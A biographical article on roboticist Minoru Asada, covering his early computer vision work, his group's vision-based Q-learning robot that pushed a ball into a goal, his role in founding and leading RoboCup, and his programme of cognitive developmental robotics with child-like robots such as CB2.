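# Minoru Asada: a career in robotics, from computer vision to cognitive developmental robotics

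## Training, computer vision and a robot that learned to shoot a ball, to 1996

Minoru Asada (born 1953) is a Japanese roboticist who trained at Osaka University and spent most of his career there. He began in computer vision, turned in the 1990s to robots that learn by trial and error, helped found the robot soccer competition RoboCup, and later became a leading proponent of cognitive developmental robotics. Robohub's *ShanghAI Lectures* (2014) presents that field as a union of developmental psychology, neuroscience and robotics. Its researchers build robots that acquire abilities through their bodies and through interaction with people, both to explain human development and to design better robots.

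### Blocks in motion

Asada took three degrees in control engineering at Osaka: a bachelor's in 1977, a master's in 1979 and a doctorate in 1982, according to Bibliotheca Alexandrina's *Minoru Asada*, a speaker's biography. Saburo Tsuji supervised the doctorate. Its subject was moving pictures of blocks. Asada (1982), in *Understanding of Three-Dimensional Motions in Trihedral World*, asked how a computer could get from a sequence of flat line drawings to a description of what the blocks were doing in space. ("Trihedral" means that three faces meet at every corner.)

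Shimon Ullman had shown in 1979 that four points in three successive views are enough to recover a rigid object's shape and motion, provided that one already knows which points correspond between views. Matching points is difficult with blocks, because corners vanish and new ones appear as a block turns. Asada adopted David Huffman's scheme, which labels each line in a drawing by the kind of edge it depicts, and drew up a table of how the labels at a corner can change during a rotation. The program used the table to match whole blocks from frame to frame and then match their corners. It could also work with three points instead of Ullman's four, since three corners of one block are certain to move rigidly together. A flat drawing still leaves two possible shapes, the true one and its reflection in depth, and the program used the edge labels to tell them apart.

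That gave the movement from each frame to the next, but Asada did not think a list of displacements amounted to understanding. His example was a walking man, whom people describe as swinging his hands because they measure the hands' motion against his body, not the room. The program therefore looked for a main body in each group of jointly moving blocks, the one whose axis of rotation kept a constant direction, and described the other blocks in coordinates fixed to it. In one input sequence, a large block slides to the right while turning, and two small blocks revolve on its sides. The small blocks follow complicated paths to an outside viewer, but relative to the large block, each turns about a fixed axis.

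The drawings were computer-generated and noise-free, so the thesis did not show whether its methods would work on camera images. Asada had also worked with real footage, on a simpler problem. *Automatic analysis of moving images* (Yachida, Asada and Tsuji, 1981) described a system that detects and tracks moving objects in cine film and videotape from fields such as biology, medicine and meteorology, and measures their linear and angular velocities.

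### From blocks to mobile robots

In April 1982 Asada became a research associate in control engineering at Osaka University. He was a visiting researcher at the University of Maryland's Center for Automation Research from August 1986 to October 1987. Early in 1988 he moved to Osaka's engineering faculty, where he joined a department of mechanical engineering for computer-controlled machinery. *Asada Minoru*, an Osaka University staff page, dates the move to February, while *Organization Members*, an older curriculum vitae from the university, dates it to March. He became associate professor in April 1989 and full professor in April 1995.

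Asada's publications from these years, as listed in the computer science bibliography dblp, moved fairly steadily toward using vision to help robots get around. Papers on motion in the blocks world came out in 1983 and 1984, followed by work on recovering the orientation of a surface from a pattern of stripes projected onto it and, from the mid-1980s, on vision for mobile robots. By 1988 he was publishing on how a mobile robot could build a three-dimensional model of its surroundings from its sensors, and by 1990 on map building.

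Asada won a research award from the Information Processing Society of Japan in 1989 and the best paper award at the 1992 International Conference on Intelligent Robots and Systems (IROS), one of the field's main meetings. The biographies do not name the paper that won in 1992. dblp lists four candidates that Asada wrote with Yoshiaki Shirai, all about vision: segmenting a scene with several kinds of sensor, recovering cylindrical shapes from shading and contour, interpreting single colour images, and matching stereo pairs. The award therefore cannot have been for the learning robot, which came later.

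### Why learning, and how Q-learning works

Asada, Noda and colleagues (1995) argued for the change of direction in *Purposive Behavior Acquisition for a Robot by Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a Japanese journal paper whose manuscript dates from March 1994. They wrote that computer vision had made the reconstruction of three dimensions from two its central problem, and had pursued precision in the hope that the result would serve any task. The drawback is that a robot that has to act must then convert this general description into whatever its task requires. If the task is to avoid obstacles, an office full of untidy desks and a field full of rocks may as well be the same place, but a geometric reconstruction makes them look entirely different. Asada and his colleagues argued that it was better to build the description from the task and the robot's own actions from the start. Asada's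 thesis had itself been an exercise in reconstruction, so this was partly a criticism of his own earlier programme.

They also had a quarrel with the main alternative. Rodney Brooks's behaviour-based robots reacted quickly to their surroundings, but they were poor at reaching a distant goal, and a programmer still had to write each behaviour by hand. Reinforcement learning promised to remove the programmer, or most of him. In reinforcement learning a machine learns by trial and error, adjusting its actions to collect more reward. At each moment it is in some state *s*, one of the distinct situations it can tell apart; it takes an action *a*, receives a reward *r* and arrives in a new state *s′*. The quantity to maximise is the discounted sum of rewards

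r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount γ, a number below 1, makes a late reward worth less than an early one.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 Cambridge thesis, does this without a model of the world. It keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each pair of state and action: the running estimate of the discounted reward that will follow from taking that action there and acting as well as possible afterwards. All entries usually start at zero. After every action the program changes one of them:

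Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The maximum is taken over the actions *a′* available in the new state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. If the only reward is 1, for a goal, and γ is 0.8, the action that scores comes to have a value of 1, the best action one step earlier 0.8, the one before that 0.64, and so on. Once the values in the table stop changing, the robot only has to look up its current state and take the action with the highest value.

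### The ball-shooting robot

*Purposive Behavior Acquisition for a Real Robot by Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Asada, Noda and colleagues, 1996) gives the full account of the experiment in English. Asada's co-authors were Shoichi Noda and Sukoya Tawaratsumida, both master's students, and Koh Hosoda, a research associate. The task was for a small radio-controlled vehicle to push a ball into a goal. The vehicle carried one Sony camcorder with a 36-degree field of view and sent a new picture every 33 milliseconds to computers beside the field, which found the red ball and the blue goal, chose a command and radioed it back. The program had no figures for the size of the ball, the position of the goal, the focal length of the camera or the mechanics of the vehicle.

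The state was a very coarse description of the image. The ball could be left, centre or right, and small, medium or large, which makes 9 cases. The goal had the same two properties plus an apparent orientation (facing left, front or right), which makes 27. With both in view, there were therefore 9 × 27 = 243 states. When the ball or goal went out of view, the program remembered the side on which it had disappeared. This adds 18 states with only the ball in view, 54 with only the goal and 4 with neither, for a total of 319. The memory was added because early simulations had treated "ball lost" as a single state, in which the robot wandered at random because it had no indication of which way to turn.

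Each of the two drive motors could run forward, stop or run backward, so there were 9 commands. The robot received a reward of 1 for scoring a goal and 0 otherwise. Asada and colleagues considered rewarding closeness to the goal, which would have sped up learning, but expected the robot to get stuck in positions that looked good but did not lead to a goal. They used a discount factor of 0.8, and simulations showed clearly how this setting affected play. At 0.999, which barely reduces the value of later rewards, the robot manoeuvred at length for a safe shot, while at 0.6 it shot immediately.

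Textbook examples of reinforcement learning at the time mostly used a grid, where the action "forward" moves the learner exactly one square. With a camera, the effect of a movement depends on distance. Close to the goal, a small movement changes the image a great deal, while far away the robot can drive forward for some time and the goal still counts as "small". Asada and colleagues called this the state-action deviation problem, and in their analysis it made the outcome of a command too variable for learning to converge. The update formula also causes a problem if "forward" is the best command in the state "goal far" and the robot is still in that state afterwards. The new evidence is then only 0.8 times the old value, so the estimate shrinks even though the command was right. At a learning rate of 0.25, ten such commands in a row would reduce the estimate by about 40%.

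They fixed this by redefining an action. The nine motor commands became "action primitives", and the robot repeated one primitive until the state changed. The program updated the table only then, treating all the repetitions as a single action. The number of repetitions did not enter the calculation, so the discount depended on the number of state changes and not on time. The fix is crude, but it suits a table with so few and such uneven states.

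### Learning from Easy Missions

A robot starting from a random position almost never scores, and without a goal it gets no reward to learn from. When Asada and colleagues trained the robot this way, the learning had not converged after a week on a Silicon Graphics workstation, and the robot had run off the field in nearly every attempt. The Japanese paper of 1995 gives a convergence time of about one day on the same type of machine, without any special training schedule, and neither paper explains the difference. Mahadevan and Connell, who had taught a real robot with bump and sonar sensors to push boxes, had dealt with slow learning by splitting the job into three subtasks and training each separately. Asada's group kept the task whole and started the robot near the goal, then further away as it improved. They named the method Learning from Easy Missions.

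The argument for it rests on an idealised count. Picture the states as a single line leading to the goal, *k* steps long, with *m* possible actions at every step and only one of them right. A learner that starts at the far end needs up to *m*ᵏ trials to reach the goal the first time, and when it does, only the value of the last step changes, since every other update has copied a zero from a neighbouring zero. It then needs up to *m*ᵏ⁻¹ trials to carry the value back one more step, and so on. With 9 actions and 4 steps the total is

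6,561 + 729 + 81 + 9 = 7,380 trials.

A learner that starts one step from the goal needs at most 9 trials to find the right action. Each additional step back adds at most 9 more, because the next state already has a value to copy, so a learner that starts four steps away needs at most 4 × 9 = 36 trials.

The count assumes that actions always have the same result, that the trainer knows the exact order of the states, and that a state counts as learned the first time its value rises above zero. It also assumes that finding one action in nine takes at most 9 trials, though a learner choosing at random can need more. None of the assumptions about the world holds on the soccer field, as Asada and colleagues acknowledged, and anyone who knew the complete order of the states would not need learning. In practice, they had a rough order along one property. A large goal is nearer than a medium one,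 and a medium one is nearer than a small one, whatever else is in the picture. Their second estimate, for this situation, was that if learning time without the method grows as eⁿ for *n* states, then with *m* ordered groups it grows as *m* × eⁿᐟᵐ. For three groups, the growth is still exponential, but with a third of the exponent. The abstract's claim that the method reduces learning time from exponential to almost linear therefore applies to the ideal case and to a test on a simulated grid, where the trainer knew the full order and the measured curve was nearly straight.

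The program also needed a rule for when to move on. It added up, over all the states in the current group, how much the best Q-value had changed during a fixed interval, and went on to harder starting positions once the sum fell below a threshold:

ε = α · (1 − γ)/γ · Σ max Q(s, a)

The reasoning is that once a group has settled, the ordinary jitter of moving between neighbouring groups should not shift its values by more than this. In the soccer simulation, the robot moved from "goal large" to "goal medium" after about 1.5 million time steps and to "goal small" after about 4.7 million, or some 43 hours of play at 33 milliseconds a step. When the trainers kept the robot at the easiest starts throughout, the values ended only slightly lower, and far above those from random starts. This result is the most persuasive evidence for the method on the task itself, because rough knowledge of what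 is easy was apparently enough.

### How well it worked

In simulation, the learned policy scored in 78.5% of attempts. Asada and colleagues compared it with conventional servo control, in which an engineer writes equations that steer the robot to reduce the measured error in angle and distance.

| Method, in simulation | Success rate | Mean steps to a goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Servo control, one controller | 72.3% | 64.3 |
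| Servo control, two controllers | 98.6% | 73.2 |
| Q-learning | 78.5% | 56.6 |

The better servo system was much more reliable than the learned policy, but it relied on the focal length, the wheel spacing and the distance to the ball, and it took longer because it kept swinging to line up ball and goal. The learned policy was also compared with about twenty lines of if-then rules written by a student who had watched the simulated robot for a long time. His rules scored about as often and took roughly 10% fewer steps. This comparison is a stronger challenge to the method, since the rules used only the same coarse picture as the learned policy. Asada and colleagues replied that the learned policy came close to the rules' performance without human intervention.

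They tested the policy almost 100 times on the real vehicle, and it scored in about 60% of the trials. The margin of error for that many trials is about ten percentage points either way, so the drop from simulation is real but its size is uncertain. They blamed first the ball, which was not perfectly balanced and rolled off in odd directions, and then image noise. The program read the whole state correctly only about 60% of the time and got it completely wrong about 15% of the time. The robot's success rate despite these errors supports the use of coarse states. An isolated misreading lasted only a thirtieth of a second, and when the ball and goal were both near the centre of the picture, the right command was "forward" however large the ball appeared.

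All the learning took place in simulation. The real robot executed a finished table and did not improve with practice, as Asada and colleagues stated in the paper's conclusion. Their claim that this was, as far as they knew, the first application of Q-learning to a real robot task with real-time vision therefore covers the task and the vision but not the trial and error. "Without human intervention" also needs qualifying. People chose the colours, the categories of size and position, the nine commands, the reward, the discount and the order of difficulty, and they built the simulator from rough measurements of the vehicle, the ball and the floor. The categories also had a gap. On the field, a robot standing between the ball and the goal could not score, because none of its 319 states indicated that it should go round. Asada and colleagues regarded the construction of the state space as the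 most serious open problem, and thought that ideally the robot should build its own from experience. In two papers at IROS 1996, the group tried to let the learner divide up its sensor readings for itself.

A conference version of the paper was one of ten candidates, out of more than 1,000 submissions, for the best paper award at the 1995 IEEE International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA), according to *Purposive Behavior Acquisition for a Real Robot by Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, an entry of the same title by Asada, Noda and colleagues in an online history of Japanese robotics. The work also won the best paper award of the Robotics Society of Japan. The history entry and Bibliotheca Alexandrina date that award to 1996, the older Osaka University curriculum vitae gives 1995, and the Osaka University staff page lists it under both years. Asada joined the society's board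 in 1996 and was general chair of IROS the same year.

In an interview with Ferrein and Steinbauer (2016), published in *Looking Back on 20 Years of RoboCup*, Asada recalled that very few people had applied reinforcement learning to real robots when his group began. He said soccer then provided research problems that would have been hard to find otherwise. The Japanese paper of 1995 had already listed one of these problems as future work, that of a field with several players, some cooperating and some in the way.

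## RoboCup: founding, first tournament and presidency, 1993 to 2008 and after

RoboCup is a yearly international robot soccer competition that began in 1997. Its stated goal is a team of humanoid robots that can beat the human World Cup champions by 2050. Asada helped plan it, ran one of its first three leagues and later served as its president.

### How the competition began

Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia proposed robot soccer before Asada and his colleagues did, in a 1992 paper, and his student Michael Sahota built a small field where two robots played each other under an overhead camera. According to RoboCup's official history, the Japanese plan began independently, at a workshop on grand challenges in artificial intelligence in Tokyo in October 1992. The researchers studied whether a soccer project was technically and financially feasible, drafted rules and built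 prototypes. In June 1993 Asada, Yasuo Kuniyoshi of Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony's Computer Science Laboratory decided to launch a "Robot J-League", named after Japan's new professional soccer league. Within a month, so many researchers abroad had asked to join that the founders renamed it the Robot World Cup Initiative.

In August 1995, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Montreal, they announced that the first tournament would accompany the next IJCAI two years later. This gave the teams time to find money and build robots. A trial event took place in Osaka in November 1996 at IROS, the robotics conference that Asada chaired that year. It included a simulation competition with eight teams and a demonstration of real robots.

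Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University, another founder, dates RoboCup's start later, to a 1996 workshop that Asada and Kitano organised in Japan. In Robohub's *A history of RoboCup with Manuela Veloso* (2026), she recalled flying there from a robot soccer contest in South Korea and said the group decided at the workshop to hold a competition. The two accounts can both be true if the workshop settled the leagues and rules of an event that the Japanese founders had already announced.

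The leagues followed the founders' research. Itsuki Noda of the Electrotechnical Laboratory had written a soccer simulator, so he ran a simulation league, which also let people without robots take part. Veloso and her student Peter Stone worked on teams of small robots that a computer steered by radio, using one camera above the field. Veloso, Kitano and Dominique Duhaut took charge of the small-size league, and she suggested a ping-pong table as the field because people could find one anywhere. Asada had bigger wheeled robots with onboard cameras, such as the ball-shooting vehicle, and the founders created the middle-size league to include research like his.

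The size limits also had a technical reason. A small-size robot could cover at most 180 square centimetres of floor, and a middle-size robot 2,000. Asada, Stone and colleagues (1997) explained in *The RoboCup Physical Agent Challenge* that the small league used overhead sensing because its robots had little room for sensors. Researchers who wanted to study what a robot can do from its own point of view needed the larger class.

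### Why soccer

For decades, chess had given artificial intelligence a standard problem on which researchers could compare methods and measure progress by a program's rating. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, and Kitano, Asada and their fellow founders argued in a joint paper, *RoboCup*, that the field needed a successor to chess. Soccer poses difficulties of the physical world that chess does not. The situation changes while a player is thinking. Each player sees only part of the field, through noisy sensors that deliver pictures rather than symbols. Control is spread across a team rather than held in one program.

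Kitano and colleagues also called RoboCup a "landmark project", meaning one whose goal has little economic value in itself but requires developing valuable technology to reach it. Their model was the Apollo programme. At this stage the goal was to beat Brazil's World Cup team. They set no deadline and expected it to take decades, "if not centuries".

Matches are a poor measure of robots' abilities, since a team can win because its opponent's battery fails. The 1997 challenge paper therefore proposed separate tests of moving, catching and passing a ball. In the first test, a middle-size robot had to move the ball into a circle with a radius of 25 centimetres, first on an empty field, then among stationary obstacles and finally among moving ones. Asada and colleagues intended the tests to compare very different designs, from complete hand-coding to learning with almost no prior knowledge. Their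 claim that a robot with such skills could "move anything to anywhere" was too broad. The floor was flat, and they recommended colour-coding the objects (a red ball, a blue goal, yellow opponents) because vision systems of the time could not reliably pick out moving things in a natural scene.

### Nagoya, August 1997

The first tournament ran at the Nagoya Congress Center from 25 to 28 August 1997. Veloso remembers it as Osaka, probably because of the trial event there, but the organisers' page by Sony CSL, Kitano's laboratory, confirms that it was Nagoya. Sources differ on the number of teams. Noda, Suzuki and colleagues (1998), in *RoboCup-97*, counted 29 in simulation and ten with real robots, while Asada later recalled 30 or 35 altogether. RoboCup's official figure of more than 40 may be a count of entries, since the organisers' list from mid-August had 42.

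More than 5,000 people came. The organisers had warned them that games might start late or not at all. Asada recalled in his 2016 interview with Ferrein and Steinbauer that one robot stood still and another kept hitting the wall. He had to tell reporters that the game had already started when they asked when it would begin.

The organisers listed five teams in the middle-size league. Asada's team, the Trackies, met the University of Southern California's Dreamteam in the final. They drew, as they had in an earlier round, and shared the title. Each Dreamteam robot carried its own computer and followed rules that its programmers had written for its position on the field. The Trackies' robots had learned their behaviour by trial and error, but relied on a computer beside the field. The two draws did not show which approach was better.

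To keep the contest tied to research, the founders created a Scientific Challenge Award equal in standing to the championships and open only to teams that presented their methods at the workshop. The first award went to Sean Luke of the University of Maryland for simulated teams that had evolved by playing one another.

### How the Trackies worked

The Trackies of 1997 and 1998 were radio-controlled model cars that sent camera pictures to a host computer, as the ball-shooting robot had. Takahashi, Nakamura and colleagues (1998), in *Vision-based robot learning towards RoboCup*, described two skills the robots had learned in simulation and then used in Nagoya: shooting, and shooting while avoiding an opponent. For the second skill, the learner acquired shooting and avoiding separately and then learned to coordinate them. This kept the task manageable, but the number of states was still huge,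 and situations that called for different actions could look the same to a robot with a narrow field of view.

Radio noise made the cars unreliable in matches, and Suzuki, Kato and colleagues (2000), in *The Team Description of Osaka University "Trackies-99"*, blamed it for poor play in both years. For 1999 the team built a ten-kilogram robot with its computer on board. They also changed the learning method because the old states had sharp boundaries. A ball was either "small" or "medium", so a tiny change in the image could switch the robot from one state to the other.

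The new method lays a grid over the measurements and describes each situation by how close it lies to the surrounding grid points. With two measurements, suppose the situation lies a fraction *u* of the way across a grid square and a fraction *v* of the way up. The four corners then receive the weights

(1 − u)(1 − v), u(1 − v), (1 − u)v and uv,

which always add up to 1. At u = 0.25 and v = 0.5, for example, the two left-hand corners get 0.375 each and the two right-hand corners 0.125 each. The weights change smoothly as the robot moves, and the same scheme describes its actions. Suzuki and colleagues showed it working on a real robot that chased a ball, a much simpler task than a match.

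### Learning among other robots

Other players cause a deeper problem for Q-learning, which assumes that an action in a given state always has the same possible results with the same probabilities. That assumption fails if a teammate is moving, particularly if it is also learning. A single camera image also does not show how fast the ball is rolling or which way another robot is heading, so two identical images may need different responses.

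Asada and colleagues published their answer in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1999. The group had presented the core of it the year before in Uchibe's *State Space Construction for Behavior Acquisition in Multi Agent Environments*. The robot first moves around and records its own commands together with what it sees of each object. The program then fits a linear model of the general form

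x(t + 1) = A x(t) + B u(t)
y(t) = C x(t) + D u(t)

where *u* is the robot's command, *y* is what it sees of the object, and *x* is a short list of numbers that summarises the recent past. *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* are tables of constants that the program estimates. To find *x* it uses canonical variate analysis, a statistical technique that looks for the combinations of past commands and images that correlate most strongly with future images.

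How many numbers *x* should contain depends on the object. A goal that stays put needs fewer than a robot that moves by itself. Akaike's information criterion settles the matter by giving each candidate model the score

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where *k* is the number of constants the program had to fit and *L* is the likelihood of the recorded data under the model. The lowest score wins, so an extra number has to improve the prediction enough to pay for itself. The robot makes a separate model of each object and then uses the resulting numbers as its states for reinforcement learning.

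This was a step toward the aim that Asada had set himself after the ball-shooting experiment, to build a robot that constructs its own states from experience. *Learning Cooperative Behaviors for Vision-Based Mobile Robots*, an account of the project that funded the work, reports that in tests with real robots, one robot passed a rolling ball and another shot it successfully. More complex cooperation and competition would require a better model, according to the same account. Only one robot could learn at a time, and a person had to arrange the turns. The other robots had to keep their behaviour fixed during each turn, which opponents in a real match would not do.

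### Presidency and growth

Asada was founding vice-president of the RoboCup Federation from 1998 and its president from 2002 to 2008, according to *Minoru Asada* (2025), a profile on the website of the Swiss foundation GESDA. The competition had grown quickly before he became president. Asada, Veloso and colleagues (2000) reported in *Overview of RoboCup-98* that the second tournament, in Paris in 1998, drew more than 15,000 spectators. A league for Sony's four-legged robots became official in 1999, and RoboCupJunior, for schoolchildren, and a league for rescue robots followed in 2000. In 2001 Asada received a commendation from Japan's science and education minister for services to public understanding of science and technology.

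The 2002 tournament, in Fukuoka, was the first with a humanoid league. It took place in a baseball stadium, as Asada had dreamed, and about 50 companies showed products at an adjoining robot trade exhibition. In *An Overview of RoboCup-2002 Fukuoka/Busan*, Asada, Obst and colleagues (2003) expected the league to have large industrial, scientific and educational effects. The federation later added leagues for household and factory robots. According to Veloso, nobody planned this expansion, and new leagues appeared because community members were doing that research and the organisers did not want to turn them away.

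Asada continued to compete after his presidency. His team JoiTech won the adult-size humanoid title in Eindhoven in 2013, along with the award for best humanoid.

### Is it serious research?

In the 2016 interview, Ferrein and Steinbauer asked Asada about the criticism that RoboCup is not serious research. He pointed to the research problems that soccer had given his group, and expected new ones to keep arising because robots' perception was still far below human performance. Earlier in the interview, he had argued that RoboCup helps verify results. Before RoboCup, he said, each roboticist chose a task, made a robot perform it and wrote a paper, and nobody else could check the result. A tournament makes the robot work in an unfamiliar hall in front of an audience. Afterwards the teams share what they did, and in the simulation league they published their programs so that newcomers could start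 from them. He also said that papers on multi-robot cooperation had increased after RoboCup began, but he gave no figures, and the increase might have happened without RoboCup.

The interviewers then pointed out that the breakthroughs seemed to be coming from companies such as Google and Boston Dynamics. Asada replied that RoboCup trained the people such companies hired. He noted that Boston Dynamics had received a lot of money from DARPA, the American military research agency, and admitted that such innovation is not so easy for RoboCup participants. This is a fair defence of RoboCup as a way to train people, but Asada largely conceded the interviewers' point about where the breakthroughs were coming from.

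In a 2020 review, Asada and Oskar von Stryk argued more broadly that RoboCup has removed boundaries between organisers and participants, academia and industry, nations, short-term and long-term achievements, and university research and school education, according to *Virtual RoboCup Humanoid Open Workshops* (Asada, 2020), a set of slides summarising the review. The review emphasises the design of shared robot platforms and methods of evaluating games. Most of the studies it cites come from RoboCup's own symposium volumes. That is natural in a survey of a community's work and shows that the community kept finding research problems, but it is weak evidence of outside influence. Asada gave his best example of such influence in the interview, where he said that robots from RoboCup's rescue competition, not its soccer competition, worked in New York in 2001 and at Fukushima from 2011.

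### The 2050 goal

Progress in two-legged walking has been slow. In a roadmap for the humanoid league, RoboCup (2019) still listed walking among the main problems, 17 years after the league began. In March 2026, Veloso said the competition as a whole had "stalled a bit", with the same teams, rules and kinds of research result.

In 2025 the federation responded with its largest change since its founding, announcing that its international competition would focus only on humanoid soccer. The other leagues, including rescue and Veloso's own small-size league, can continue at regional events. Veloso explained that the extra leagues had diluted the 2050 goal and that researchers can now buy a humanoid instead of spending years building one. She hopes for 100 humanoid teams in 2027 and expects the federation to review the decision in five or ten years.

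The second reason bears on Asada's 2016 defence of the goal, which was that teams would have to invent technology along the way, such as soft skin and flexible actuators, that other fields could then use. Ten years later, robot companies are supplying the bodies, and technology is flowing into RoboCup at least as visibly as out of it. That leaves the teams with the problem the founders picked in the 1990s, which is getting several robots to play together against opponents trying to stop them.

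In the early 2000s Veloso tried to change the goal from beating human players to playing alongside them. In 2016 Asada still called the original goal valid, but he also said that reaching it within one generation was too ambitious and that the process mattered more than the result. He said RoboCupJunior existed to hand the dream to the next generation.

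## Cognitive developmental robotics and the ERATO project, 1997 to 2012

In April 1997, four months before the first RoboCup tournament, Asada became professor of adaptive machine systems in Osaka University's Graduate School of Engineering. Over the next few years he shifted his research from robots that learn a task to robots that develop. His ball-shooting robot had relied on categories that people chose for it, so its designers had to do new work for each new task.

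Children learn without a designer, but engineers could not simply copy them because nobody knew in detail how children do it. *認知発達研究の普及型ヒト型ロボット・プラットフォームを実現* (2010), a magazine article from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), starts from this problem. Researchers knew little more than that babies move at random and so discover how their muscles and limbs are related. Asada's work aimed to reverse the usual order by building a robot as blank as a newborn, studying how it learns to move, and then asking whether humans learn in the same way.

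### The programme

Asada, MacDorman and colleagues (2001) named the approach in *Cognitive developmental robotics as a new paradigm for the design of humanoid robots*. Asada's co-authors were Karl MacDorman, Hiroshi Ishiguro and Yasuo Kuniyoshi, who had helped launch RoboCup. They wrote that robots could not yet communicate with people or carry out a variety of complex tasks in the real world, and proposed building robots that acquire these abilities through interaction. The designer must therefore plan the robot's surroundings and how people teach it, as well as its internal workings.

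The programme depends on embodiment, the idea that a body's shape, materials and senses help to produce intelligence. JST's *Cognitive Developmental Robotics Approach*, a later statement by Asada's project, adopts Kuniyoshi's version, in which the body limits how an agent can interact with its surroundings and so gives the interaction a structure from which the agent can learn. A baby's arm, for example, folds toward its head, so even aimless movements often bring the hand to the face. Other people matter in a similar way. A parent who holds a child upright lets the child practise standing before it can stand alone.

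The third element is the constructive approach, in which researchers test a theory of the mind by building something that works as the theory describes. They take a hypothesis from neuroscience or psychology, simulate whatever is hard to build (a growing body, for instance), test the model on robots, animals or people, and revise it. They also scan brains and use robots in psychological experiments, where a robot can repeat exactly the same behaviour for every participant.

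One of the group's early models, for example, dealt with joint attention, in which a baby learns to look where an adult is looking. The robot had to learn how far to turn its head for each position of the caregiver's head, without being told when it had found the right object. If there are five objects in random places and the robot looks at one by chance, about one look in five lands on the object the caregiver is watching. The two head positions are related in the same way each time this happens, but have no consistent relation on the other looks. If the robot learns from every look, the correct relation therefore grows stronger while the wrong ones tend to cancel out. The robot did learn to follow the caregiver's gaze in a simplified setting.

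A result like this proves that a mechanism is sufficient, but babies might use a different mechanism that produces the same behaviour. Comparison with human data is therefore at least as important to the approach as the robot.

In 2009 Asada and seven co-authors published *Cognitive Developmental Robotics: A Survey*, which ordered the field's models by developmental stage, from fetal movement to communication. The fetus and young infant first form a representation of their own body, which leads to skills such as reaching, crawling and walking. Social abilities follow: joint attention, imitation of sounds and actions, empathy, and finally language. Asada's project team acknowledged a gap between the early and later stages. Neuroscientists describe the early stages in terms of internal mechanisms, while psychologists describe the later ones in terms of observed behaviour, so a model of one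 does not lead naturally to a model of the other.

### Was Asada the founder?

Asada has a good claim to the name "cognitive developmental robotics" and to the Japanese programme, but several groups reached the wider idea at about the same time, although biographies sometimes present him as the field's founder. In *Developmental robotics*, Lungarella, Metta and colleagues (2003) traced the practice of building creatures to understand minds back to Masao Toda in 1982 and Valentino Braitenberg in 1984, and considered adding development a small conceptual step. Among engineers who had taken child development as a model, they cited Rodney Brooks's group in 1998 and Giorgio Metta's own work in 2000 alongside Asada's 2001 paper. They also cited meetings on the subject under Juyang Weng in 2000 and Christian Balkenius in 2001. *Developmental Robots: A New Paradigm*, a paper from the same period,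 describes robots that people "raise" through real-time interaction.

Asada's project acknowledged that similar approaches existed and claimed only to place more emphasis on human and humanoid cognitive development. Asada also shares the credit in CiNet's *浅田 稔*, a profile on the website of a Japanese brain research centre, where he writes that "we" proposed and promoted the field. His co-authors deserve that credit, since Kuniyoshi supplied the definition of embodiment and led the work on fetal development, and Ishiguro led the group that built the project's best-known robot. It is fair to call Asada a co-founder of developmental robotics and the main organiser of the branch that he and his co-authors named.

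### Synergistic intelligence

Asada's largest organising effort was a project under ERATO, a JST programme that funds a large project led by one research director for about five years. The project was called Synergistic Intelligence, meaning intelligence that arises from the interaction of body, brain, environment and other people. It ran from September 2005 to March 2011, according to JST's project page, *浅田共創知能システムプロジェクト*. Some accounts give its end date as 2012, when papers from the project were still coming out.

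Koh Hosoda, who had worked on the ball-shooting robot, led a group in Osaka that studied the body. His robots had an internal skeleton and air-powered artificial muscles, arranged as in human anatomy. The group proposed that turning the legs outward helps babies begin to walk, measured babies, and examined the idea on an infant robot called Pneuborn-13. Another infant robot, Pneuborn-7II, practised crawling with its spine in three postures and moved forward when the spine was extended.

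Kuniyoshi's group in Tokyo simulated a fetus, with muscles, skeleton, senses and nervous system, inside a model of the womb. It began to move its limbs spontaneously and touch its face in the same order as human fetuses do, and the outcome depended heavily on what it could feel. When the researchers moved the simulated fetus to an environment like that after birth, crawling and rolling over emerged. The group also built Noby, a robot modelled on a nine-month-old, which learned actions suited to rattles, castanets and a keyboard.

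Ishiguro's group, also in Osaka, studied social interaction. Toshio Inui's group in Kyoto looked for the brain mechanisms by scanning healthy adults and running experiments with children who had autism or Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that impairs spatial abilities. The group suggested that people with Williams syndrome have trouble tracing figures because they fail to convert what they see into positions relative to their own body.

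### CB2 and its successors

Ishiguro's group presented CB2, the Child-robot with Biomimetic Body, in 2007. It was about 130 centimetres tall, with soft silicone skin, two cameras and two microphones. JST's *Development of research platforms* lists 56 actuators and about 200 touch sensors. IndustryWeek's *Japanese Child Robot Mimicks Infant Learning*, an Agence France-Presse story from April 2009, gives a weight of 33 kilograms, 197 sensors and 51 air-driven "muscles". The count of 51 may leave out actuators not driven by air, but neither source explains the difference.

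In the theory, a child develops with an adult's help, so the robot was designed to be safe to handle and to make people want to help it. Air made its joints slightly springy, so a person could pull it up by the arms or move its limbs to show it an action. Its childlike appearance was meant to encourage people to do so.

In the main experiment, a person helped CB2 rise to its feet. JST describes this as the world's first study of physical interaction with a life-sized humanoid. Using a few overall measures of the interaction, the researchers could distinguish successful attempts from failures. They then had the robot improve its movement based on how well the helper thought it had gone. In another study, they analysed the patterns of touch on CB2's skin when people handled it, to find out how a robot might learn to tell itself from others.

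CB2 was also awkward to use. Its air-driven joints responded to commands after a long delay, so it could not follow a path precisely. It could not stand or walk without support, it depended on external equipment, and it was hard to maintain. The group therefore developed three robots that used ordinary electric motors and that researchers without engineering training could operate.

| Robot | Height | Motors or actuators | Touch sensors | Intended use |
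| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CB2 | 130 cm | 56 | about 200 | Close physical contact with people |
| M3-Neony | 50 cm | 22 | 90 | Learning to move |
| M3-Kindy | 110 cm | 42 | 109 | Face-to-face interaction |
| M3-Synchy | 30 cm | 17, including two for wheels | none listed | Groups of robots and people |

M3-Neony learned to crawl by a method that JST's *Overview of the results* calls a biased random walk. In such a method, the robot varies its movements at random and favours the direction of change that has just brought an improvement. The method doesn't require a model of the robot's body, but the robot must be able to fall over many times without breaking, as Neony could.

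### How a fetus could learn what a face looks like

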